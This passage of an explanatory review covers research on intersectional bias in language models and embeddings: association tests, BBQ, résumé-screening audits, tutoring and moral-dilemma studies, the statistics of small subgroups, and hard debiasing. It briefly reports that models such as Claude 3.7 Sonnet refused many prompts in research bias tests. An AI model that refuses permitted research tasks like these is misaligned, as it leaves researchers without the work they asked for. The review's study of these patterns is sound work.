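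Prompts that used surnames or an interview format produced fewer marked words than the other prompts. One explanation is that a group label leads the model to draw on text about the group as a whole, while a name like "Ms. Hernandez" leads it to draw on text about individuals. Another is that the model does not always connect the surname with an ethnic group, and stereotypes less only because it sometimes misses the identity. Lutz and colleagues' survey task is some evidence against the second explanation, because surnames and interviews also brought the models' answers to opinion questions closer to those of real members of the groups they were portraying.

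Descriptions of nonbinary people had the most marked words and varied the least. Descriptions of men had the fewest marked words, partly because men were the reference group, but they were also among the most varied. Among ethnic groups, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people fared worst. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group. Larger models did not do better. OLMo-2-7B had the best results, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Lutz and colleagues mainly compare genders and ethnicities separately, so their results show little about what is specific to, say, Hispanic women.

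Arimanda and Muthiah (2026), in *Invisible Influences*, studied how a persona changes a model's answers to general questions, such as what makes someone suitable for leadership. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, LLaMA-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3n five questions, with and without each of six personas. They considered three of the personas marginalised, such as a Black woman with a disability who works in corporate America, and three advantaged, including a young male gamer and an unemployed man from a poor rural background. They scored the answers with embedding tests and subtracted the score without the persona from the score with it.

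The marginalised personas lowered the score and the advantaged ones raised it in every model and for every question. In GPT-4o, the average change ranged from −0.135 for the Black woman to 0.163 for the conservative immigrant father. The meaning of these directions is unclear because Arimanda and Muthiah define a positive score as stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another. The scores also came from older encoders, including BERT and word2vec, which have stereotypes of their own, so an answer could get a different score merely because it mentions disability.

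Every persona combines several identities, but none has a counterpart that differs in only one identity, such as a Black woman without a disability. The results therefore can't show whether the combination matters. Arimanda and Muthiah also did not compare their scores with human judgements.

### Sorting words between two groups

A model that avoids stereotypes when a question is obviously about prejudice can still have them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found almost no bias. For example, when a question didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt in which the model gets a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or labels, such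 as Julia or Ben, after each.

In one test, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after seven humanities subjects and seven sciences. It wrote "girl" after five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" after two humanities and five sciences. The bias score adds the share of the girl's words that are humanities to the share of the boy's words that are sciences, and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

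The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word, 0 if it favours neither direction and −1 if it reverses the stereotype completely.

In early 2024, Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 such prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. They covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found a bias in all but two, those about Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to be more biased. In the most extreme example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Part of that result may come from the colour words themselves, since English also uses "black" to describe bad moods and disasters. The bias was smaller when African surnames replaced the word "black".

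The forced-choice format may exaggerate the bias, because the list contains two obvious kinds of word and the neatest answer assigns one kind to each group. If a model always sorted the words this way but followed the stereotype in only 60% of its answers, every answer would score 1 or −1, but the average would be just 0.2. A single perfect score like GPT-4's therefore doesn't measure how strong an association is. But the format can't explain why the answers lean one way, since a model without any associations would follow the stereotype as often as it reversed it, and its average would be close to zero. The lean therefore shows that an association exists, but not how often it would affect ordinary text.

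Bai and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading. When they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, the differences shrank. Its answers were favorable to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying the humanities 100% of the time.

No model refused to sort the words, but in a companion test models refused to make about 20% of the decisions, mostly those about guilt and weapons. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the bias score was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. For this analysis, however, GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have made its decisions consistent with the word list it had already produced.

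Each of the 21 stereotypes concerns a single identity. The design could include subgroups, for example by offering a choice between a Black woman's name and a Black man's, and then between a white woman's name and a white man's.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used the length of these steps in place of the reaction times in the human test. Length can be measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

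Lee and Lai told a model to assign men to "career" and women to "family", then asked it to categorize one name, such as Steve. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. Since the rule dictates the answer, only the amount of reasoning can indicate a stereotype. In their illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

They repeated the ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues had run on GloVe, with 20 wordings of each prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini used significantly more tokens for the unstereotypical rule in nine tests, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26, and needed 53% more tokens on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight tests, with effect sizes from 0.12 to 0.72. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical rule in all the tests of race and gender.

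The refusals were just as uneven:

| Model | Share of prompts refused | Share of its refusals that were under the stereotypical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.7% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 5.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 prompt | – |
| Qwen3-8B | None | – |

Almost all the refusals were in the tests of race. Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis because refusals tend to be longer than other answers. Including them raised o3-mini's effects on race from 0.64–0.72 to 0.78–0.82. Lee and Lai also found the abbreviation "IAT" 1,672 times in Claude's reasoning, so Claude often recognised the test. Claude's results may therefore reflect how it handles a famous test of prejudice more than how it handles names.

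All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so longer reasoning seems to be a response to any unusual pairing and is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. It is still informative that most of the models treat pairing Black names with pleasant words as unusual. Lee and Lai looked for an explanation in the content of the reasoning but did not find one. Like Bai and colleagues, they tested only single identities. Their career test uses the same women's names as Caliskan and colleagues' test, so it probably measures associations with white women.

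Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's answers less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning lowered bias on association tests by up to 91%, but that the effect depended on the type of model and the stereotype. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with medical use in mind and found that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. The average bias in its association tests was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status.

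### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a large set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one, a Black man and then a white woman walk up to someone sitting under a tree, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the model can choose it instead of having to pick one of the two people. A longer version adds that the man was lost and the woman was looking for cannabis, which makes the woman the right answer.

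Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on the two parts of BBQ that combine identities, using 5,232 questions about race and gender and 2,880 about race and class. Half of the questions in each part were ambiguous. They also asked 448 of the questions 20 times each, with the same wording, to see whether the answers were stable.

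| Model | Ambiguous questions right, race and gender | Ambiguous questions right, race and class | Average agreement with the model's most common answer | Ambiguous questions with at least one stereotyped answer in 20 runs (out of 224) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 46% | 73% | 224 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 82% | 99.7% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 97% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 91% | 98.5% | 12 |
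| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 99% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 89% | 99.5% | 5 |

All the models except Llama-3 nearly always recognised when a question about race and gender had no answer. They did less well on questions about race and class. Gemma-3 was the most consistent model, but only 88% of its repeated answers were right, so it often repeated the same mistake.

The last column makes Llama-3 look thoroughly prejudiced, but its errors had almost no direction. The benchmark's bias score for ambiguous questions is:

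bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

For race and gender, Llama-3's accuracy was 0.24 and its bias score 0.01, which means that it guessed far too often but nearly at random, with about 51% of its guesses fitting the stereotype. A model that guesses at random this often will almost certainly give at least one stereotyped answer in 20 tries. Even a good model that gives one stereotyped answer in a hundred would have 18% of the questions flagged in this column.

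When the text did contain the answer, all six models were 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate on race and class if the answer fitted a stereotype. For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report that five of the six were more accurate when the answer contradicted a stereotype, but they also report bias scores of 0.94 to 0.99 for the same five. These scores can hardly measure bias. GPT-4o's score of 0.98 means that 99% of its definite answers fitted the stereotype, but it also got 91% of the questions right. Both are possible only if the stereotyped answer was right for at least nine out of ten questions. In a balanced set, a model that made no mistakes would score zero. For all six models, the reported accuracy on answers that contradict a stereotype is also identical to the bias score, which suggests an error in one of the two columns.

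Boufaied and colleagues also used two measures of fairness between subgroups. The first is the largest gap between a subgroup's rate of favourable answers and the overall rate, after each gap is multiplied by the subgroup's share of the data. All the values were 0.03 or less, but a subgroup that makes up 3% of the data can't score above 0.03, however badly a model treats it. The second measure is the ratio between two subgroups' rates. For race and class, when the text contained the answer, some subgroups got favourable answers up to three times as often as others. This measure doesn't account for which answer was right, however, so even a perfect model could show such a gap. For most models on race and gender, the ratio was infinite because at least one subgroup got no favourable answers.

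The choice of questions limits what the study can show about subgroups. Boufaied and colleagues kept only questions in which the two people differ in both race and gender, such as a Black man and a white woman. If a model wrongly picks the Black man, the reason could be his race, his gender or the combination. The questions they removed, in which the two people differ only in race or only in gender, would have helped to separate these explanations.

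### Caste, religion and indirect cues

BBQ covers American stereotypes, but researchers have written Chinese, Korean, Basque and Indian versions. Of the studies of these versions that Boufaied and colleagues list, only the one on the Indian version examined subgroups. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Indian version for questions about caste, the hereditary social ranking found in India. It covers one identity at a time and replaces labels and names with cues. For example, "Person A prays namaz" indicates a Muslim, and "Person A wears Janeu", a sacred thread, indicates a Brahmin, a member of a high caste. The researchers started with 140 cues and kept the 64 on which student annotators largely agreed, which left no cues for race.

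These are the average bias scores of eight open models on ambiguous questions:

| Identity | Stated outright | Signalled by a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Class | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Religion | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Region | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The models correctly answered "unknown" 27% of the time with cues, compared with 88% with labels. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, accuracy was at least 93%, so the unusual format did not cause the drop. A model may still take a cue as a hint that it is supposed to use, for example when a prompt mentions that one person has wrinkles and then asks who forgets things. That would also be stereotyping, since wrinkles are not evidence of a bad memory.

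The three closed models did better, though an average can mislead. GPT-5-mini's overall bias score with cues was 0.00, but this was because its scores of 0.36 for region and −0.19 for religion cancelled out. Asking the open models to reason step by step lowered their average score from 0.32 to 0.14, but slightly raised Phi-4-mini's. Caste bias also persisted under the most effective prompt, which included worked examples. The caste score fell to 0.19, while the scores for all other identities were close to zero.

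The way people speak can also be a cue. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) adapts the Implicit Association Test to measure how strongly people associate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch shared by several ethnic groups, with people with a migration background.

A single cue can also signal a subgroup. Vedula and colleagues acknowledge that a burka indicates a woman as well as a Muslim, so a question that uses it to represent Muslims is about Muslim women. Researchers could test subgroups deliberately by combining cues. For instance, a homeless person who wears a sacred thread would represent a poor Brahmin, for whom the stereotypes of caste and class conflict.

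## Subgroup differences in hiring, grading and other model decisions

When a language model ranks job applicants, a stereotype can keep someone from getting an interview, which is an allocative harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its screening software. The plaintiffs allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Outsiders can rarely inspect such products, so researchers mostly run experiments on language models that employers could use to screen applicants.

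### Matched audits

In a matched audit, the decision-maker gets documents that are identical except for a name or a stated identity. If the decisions differ, the candidates' qualifications can't be the reason. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious résumés to employers. Caliskan and colleagues reused the names from one of these field experiments for WEAT.

Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in their first and last names, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each should get a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. Across all pairs, it therefore chose white candidates more often than Black candidates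 by 2.12 percentage points.

When a model chooses between two candidates, their order can matter more than their names. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman over the man 54.8% of the time, but chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. An audit of this kind therefore has to show every pair in both orders. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested a résumé without a name, and found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. An audit that only compares the three groups with each other could miss this effect.

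Most audits report a race effect and a gender effect. To find out whether the combination matters, researchers also need the interaction. Suppose that a model gives the same résumé these average scores out of 100, depending on the name:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 72 | 70 |
| Black | 71 | 65 |

Black names average 68 and white names 71, so the race effect is −3. Women average 71.5 and men 67.5, so the gender effect is 4 points in favour of women. The interaction is the difference between the two gender gaps:

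(71 − 65) − (72 − 70) = 4

If the interaction between race and gender were zero, a Black name would lower women's and men's scores by the same number of points. It lowers women's scores by 1 point and men's by 5, so the average of 3 overstates the effect for women and understates it for men.

Whether race and gender interact can depend on whether gaps are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose that 40% of white women, 20% of white men, 20% of Black women and 10% of Black men get interviews. The gender gap is 20 percentage points among white candidates and 10 among Black candidates, which is an interaction. Measured as a ratio, the gap is the same in both groups, because women are twice as likely as men to get an interview.

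### Ranking résumés by their vectors

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, audited three embedding models that turn whole documents into vectors. All three derive from the language model Mistral-7B. The audit treats hiring as a search problem:

1. Take 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, such as accountant, engineer and secondary school teacher.
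2. Make 80 copies of each résumé, with 20 first names for each of four subgroups. The surname is always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each copy and each job description in the same occupation.
4. Select the 10% of résumés most similar to the job description.
5. Test whether one group appears among them significantly more often than another.

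There are about 40,000 pairings of a résumé with a job description, so the 80 names lead to more than three million comparisons. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each pair of groups:

| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
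| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of tests, not of people. The 100% in the last row means that Black men were selected significantly less often than white men in every test, not that no Black men were selected.

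Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the effects of race and gender aren't simply additive, since gender makes much more difference among Black candidates than among white ones. The table supports this, although they counted significant results instead of testing the interaction. The overall preference for men is harder to explain. Men were preferred in 14 of the 27 tests, but white men were preferred over white women in only five, and Black men over Black women in only four. So in at least five tests, men were preferred overall without a significant preference for them within either race. The candidate pools and the cutoffs for the top 10% differ between these comparisons, but those differences probably don't explain the whole discrepancy.

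The race result depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that occur about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. Wilson and Caliskan report this check for race and gender separately, so it is unclear how much of white men's lead over Black men would remain with equally rare names. The gap between Black women and Black men is more robust because both sets of names were already about equally rare.

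The results also changed when Wilson and Caliskan reduced each résumé to a name and a job title. The share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase favoured women. The share of tests that favoured Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%. A name presumably has more influence on the résumé's vector when there is little other text.

### Scoring résumés with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries

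Language models that generate text can score job candidates directly. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomly drew the work experience, education and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, and randomly assigned each invented résumé a name from one of four subgroups. With so many résumés, the groups should be equally qualified on average, even though the résumés are not matched pairs.

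These are the differences in score from white men:

| | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Black | 0.379 | −0.303 | 0.682 |

The interaction is 0.682 − 0.223 = 0.459, which is larger than either gap between Black and white candidates. A Black name lowered men's scores by 0.303 but raised women's by 0.156. These effects partly cancel out. An and colleagues' estimate for race alone was −0.074, which is not significant at the 5% level, so an audit that looked only at race could have missed both effects.

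A difference of a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale can decide whether a candidate near a cutoff passes. If employers accepted every candidate with a score of at least 80, about 35% would pass. Black women's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and white women's would be 1.4 points higher, while Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. The pattern was similar when the prompt included a full job advertisement, and in jobs with many or few women or Black workers.

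In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues extended the audit to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All the models favoured women. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) first says that most models gave Black men lower scores than white men, and then that the pattern was consistent across all five. The abstract of the *PNAS Nexus* paper refers to "many models", so there was probably at least one exception.

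### Hiring audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no significant race gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points, and none significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap.

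Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model. Their results for that model also conflict with those of An and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two studies may have used different versions, and one asked for a yes-or-no decision while the other asked for a score. Such disagreements are not unusual. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive race and gender bias while the other found none.

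Gao and colleagues created candidates for all four subgroups but report race and gender separately, so their averages can't rule out a result like the one for Black men in An and colleagues' audit. Even GPT-5.4-mini could favour Black women and white men over Black men and white women, because these preferences would cancel out in both averages.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the interaction between race and gender. Six open models role-played job seekers from eight subgroups and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements contained coded exclusionary language, Black women and Black men had the lowest scores, at 6.80 and 6.78. Gender made a difference of at most 0.16 points within any racial group, and the test found no evidence of an interaction (p = 0.21). These scores measure the simulated interest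 of applicants, not the models' hiring decisions.

### Simpler explanations for some students

Models can also treat students differently. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models a student's profile and asked them to explain problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The Indian profiles combined caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and language of instruction. The American profiles replaced caste with race and school board with type of school, and left out language of instruction. Gupta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each explanation with readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to understand a text.

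Income made a significant difference in all four models, but caste, race and gender did not in most tests. For example, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of entrance-exam problems were 0.43 grade levels higher for rich Indian students than for poor ones. Most models also wrote simpler explanations for disabled students, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote more complex ones for them in the Indian tests. The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

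A simpler explanation is not always worse, and Gupta and colleagues do not say which level is best for learning. But the models had no information about the students' abilities, so they inferred what a student could handle from income or disability alone.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the disadvantages compound "non-additively", because the combined gaps are larger than any single attribute would predict, but simple addition would also produce larger gaps. If poverty lowers the grade level by 0.4 and disability by 0.7, poor disabled students will be 1.1 levels behind without any interaction. The spread of the grade levels also grew as the researchers added attributes to the profiles one by one, but independent effects would have increased it too.

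Their figures on disability and caste come closer to a test of whether the two interact. Disability lowered the level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, the official category for India's indigenous communities, and by 0.74 for students from the general category. For students from Scheduled Castes, formerly called "untouchables", the drop was 0.54. If marginalisation always compounded, the drop for Scheduled Castes should have been larger than the drop for the general category.

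### Emotion scores and moral dilemmas

Researchers found subgroup bias in other tasks before audits of chatbots became common. In *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022) examined five models trained to score emotions in English, Spanish and Arabic text. They built four sets of test sentences and a statistical method for comparing single identities with combinations. Many of the systems had significant biases related to both single identities and combinations, so the problem extends beyond English and hiring.

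Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested how models decide in 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a friend bully students and can either stay silent, which benefits the friend, or report it. Each model first decided without any information about gender or race. It then decided again after reading a label such as "woman, Hispanic", and a third time after working out the same identity from a logic puzzle (the "Puzzled" cue).

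They counted how often the identity changed a decision in the person's favour and how often it changed one against the person. The net score is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points:

| Model | Women, label | Women, puzzle | Black people, label | Black people, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.1 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
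| Ministral 8B | 7.4 | −5.8 | 7.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −6.3 | −16.5 | −6.2 | −18.4 |
| Average of 13 models | 2.8 | −0.9 | 1.9 | −1.4 |

The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With the puzzle, GPT-4o decided more often in favour of women and Black people, while Qwen3 VL did the opposite.

When models had to solve a puzzle to infer a person's identity instead of reading it from a label, the net score of every group fell on average. It fell by 3.2 points for men and up to 3.7 for the other two genders, and by 2.9 points for White people and up to 5.0 for the other four racial and religious groups. Most of the change is therefore common to all groups, and only the remainder can be discrimination between them. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a label resembles a fairness test and less fairly when they have to infer the identity, but they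 also found that in smaller models, the effort of solving a puzzle accounts for most of the gap.

### Whether Black women or Black men fare worst

Guo and Caliskan concluded from their embedding tests that bias is largest against ethnic minority women. Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men fare worst in hiring, as did An and colleagues.

Much of this conflict comes from comparing different quantities, since a group can have a very distinctive stereotype without getting the lowest scores. Guo and Caliskan's main tests measured how close Black women's names are to words from the stereotype of Black women. A résumé score is more like a general judgement of good or bad, so its nearest equivalent in the embedding tests is the comparison with pleasant and unpleasant words. In that comparison, Black men's names did worse than Black women's in all four models, as in the hiring audits. In ELMo,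 the oldest of the four, women of both races ranked above white men and Black men ranked last, as in GPT-3.5.

Another possible explanation is overcorrection. After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further to avoid prejudiced answers, which may push it too far the other way. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suspect this kind of training is the cause. It could explain why newer models tend to favour women, but not why Black men scored lower than white men, since a correction for race should have helped them too. The explanation also doesn't fit Wilson and Caliskan's audit very well. All three of their embedding models favoured white men over Black men, and two were built directly on a version of Mistral-7B that had only been trained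 to predict the next word.

The type of job seems to matter less. An and colleagues found that Black men received lower scores both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, the groups that models favored did not follow the make-up of the workforce either. However, Wilson and Caliskan also cite a test by Bloomberg reporters in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked Hispanic women first for human resources jobs twice as often as men, but rarely ranked Black women first for software engineering.

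The choice of names could also contribute. Besides the effect of frequency, some of Wilson and Caliskan's names have other associations. Abdul, on the list for Black men, suggests that the person is Muslim, and Kenya, on the list for Black women, is also the name of a country. An audit with 20 names per subgroup can't fully separate the effect of the subgroup from the effects of the particular names.

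The evidence that Black men fare worst is strongest for three embedding models and for several language models from 2023 and 2024. It is too early to extend this finding to current models, because the largest recent audit did not report results by subgroup and the only recent test for an interaction between race and gender found none.

### Whether embedding scores predict decisions

Researchers call a bias score for an embedding an intrinsic measure, and a bias score for the decisions of a system built on that embedding an extrinsic measure. If intrinsic scores predicted extrinsic ones, developers could find problems before they built the system.

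Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased by changing the balance of the training text and by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained systems on these embeddings to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the systems' errors with the embeddings' WEAT scores. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no correlation that held reliably for every task and language, so a lower WEAT score does not guarantee that a system will treat people more fairly.

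There are good reasons to expect a weak correlation. A system learns from its own training examples as well as from the embedding, and these may add a bias or teach it to ignore one. WEAT also covers only the few dozen words on its lists. Measurement error weakens the correlation further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between the things they measure will appear as a correlation of 0.5. The lack of correlation therefore shows that WEAT is a poor predictor, but it doesn't show that bias in the vectors has no effect.

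Wilson and Caliskan's audit selects résumés directly by how similar their vectors are to a job description's vector, with no later training in between. A WEAT score is a different measure, and even one computed for the same model might not predict that similarity.

Bai and colleagues found a link between GPT-4's word sorting and its decisions, but the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so the link is only weak evidence that a separate bias test would predict a later decision. Shafiei and colleagues found that even two measures of decisions on the same dilemmas can disagree, since a model's fairness rank could change merely because the identity came from a puzzle instead of a label.

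### Small groups and false alarms

Each attribute that researchers add multiplies the number of subgroups. Gupta and colleagues' eight attributes combine into 5,184 possible profiles of Indian students. They tested 100, so at least 98% of the combinations were untested. Even combinations of two attributes have few profiles. If the 100 profiles were divided evenly, each caste category would include about 12 disabled students, and a few unusual profiles could produce the differences between castes.

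The random error grows as the groups shrink. Suppose that an audit covers 10,000 separate candidates, of whom 35% get an interview. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n candidates is:

SE = √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / n)

| Equal groups | Candidates in each | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1.3 points |
| 64 | 156 | 5.4 points |

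A real gap of 1.4 points, like the one An and colleagues estimated for Black men, would be undetectable among 64 groups. Interactions are even harder to detect. With four equal groups, the interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is 1.9 points, twice that of the race or gender effect. Researchers need four times as many candidates to measure it as precisely. Matched documents reduce the error because the candidates' qualifications no longer vary, but the groups still shrink at the same rate.

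Shafiei and colleagues' design shows how quickly samples shrink when they are divided into intersectional groups. With the hardest puzzles, each model made 1,200 decisions about individuals from 15 combinations of gender and race or religion, or about 80 per combination. Only decisions that originally favoured the person can turn against them, and about a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, leaving about 26 per combination. One changed decision then moves the rate for a combination by almost 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the puzzle's average effect of 4.4 points.

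More groups also mean more comparisons. Four subgroups allow 6 pairwise comparisons, 8 allow 28 and 15 allow 105. If a model has no bias and researchers call every p-value below 0.05 significant, they should expect about 5 false positives among the 105 comparisons.

The simplest correction for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0036. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) and Grok 4.1 (p = 0.019) were no longer significant, which left seven models that favoured Black names. In Shafiei and colleagues' clearest result for a single group, the puzzle lowered women's net score in 11 of 13 models (p = 0.022). They ran this test for eight groups, so the corrected threshold would be 0.006 and the result would not be significant.

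A stricter threshold makes real bias easier to miss, especially against the smallest groups. Gupta and colleagues used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* avoided many of the comparisons by running a single test of whether the gender gap differed among the four racial groups. Such a test doesn't show which subgroup is affected, but it needs no correction for dozens of pairs, and researchers can run the detailed comparisons only when it finds a difference.

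## Why removing gender and race directions leaves subgroup bias

Researchers can try to debias an embedding that places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he" by correcting its vectors before anyone builds a system on them. The best-known method finds the direction along which words for women and men differ and removes it from every word that should be neutral. Later researchers did the same for race and religion. But a stereotype about Black women can remain after researchers remove both a gender direction and a race direction, even if each removal works perfectly.

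### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced the method, hard debiasing, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They worked with word2vec vectors from Google News and started with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one vector from the other gives a somewhat different direction for each pair, partly because words have other meanings, as when people "man" a station. They used principal component analysis to find the direction the ten differences have most in common. It accounted for most of the variation in the differences, so they treated it as the gender direction, g.

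The method then changes the vectors in two steps:

1. Neutralise: take every word that is not gendered by definition, subtract its component along g and rescale the result to length 1. "Nurse" goes through this step, but "queen" does not.
2. Equalise: take pairs such as "she" and "he", make the two vectors identical apart from gender, and place them at equal distances on opposite sides of the neutral point.

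The formula for the first step is:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, and the first is the word's component along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine of "nurse" is 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he". Neutralising sets the first number of "nurse" to 0, which gives (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. Equalising gives "she" and "he" the same second number, 0.7, and opposite first numbers, 0.71 and −0.71. "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.70 with both.

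Bolukbasi and colleagues proved that this holds for every neutralised word and every equalised pair. However, the method also removes some harmless distinctions. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" is not used this way, and equalising the two words removes that difference. They therefore also offered a softer version that reduces the gender component without removing it.

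### Race, religion and the MAC score

In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended hard debiasing to identities with more than two groups. Three groups can differ along two directions, so removing one direction may not be enough. For race, they used sets of words with at least one word per group, subtracted each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. The directions they kept span a bias subspace, which the method removes just as it would remove a single direction.

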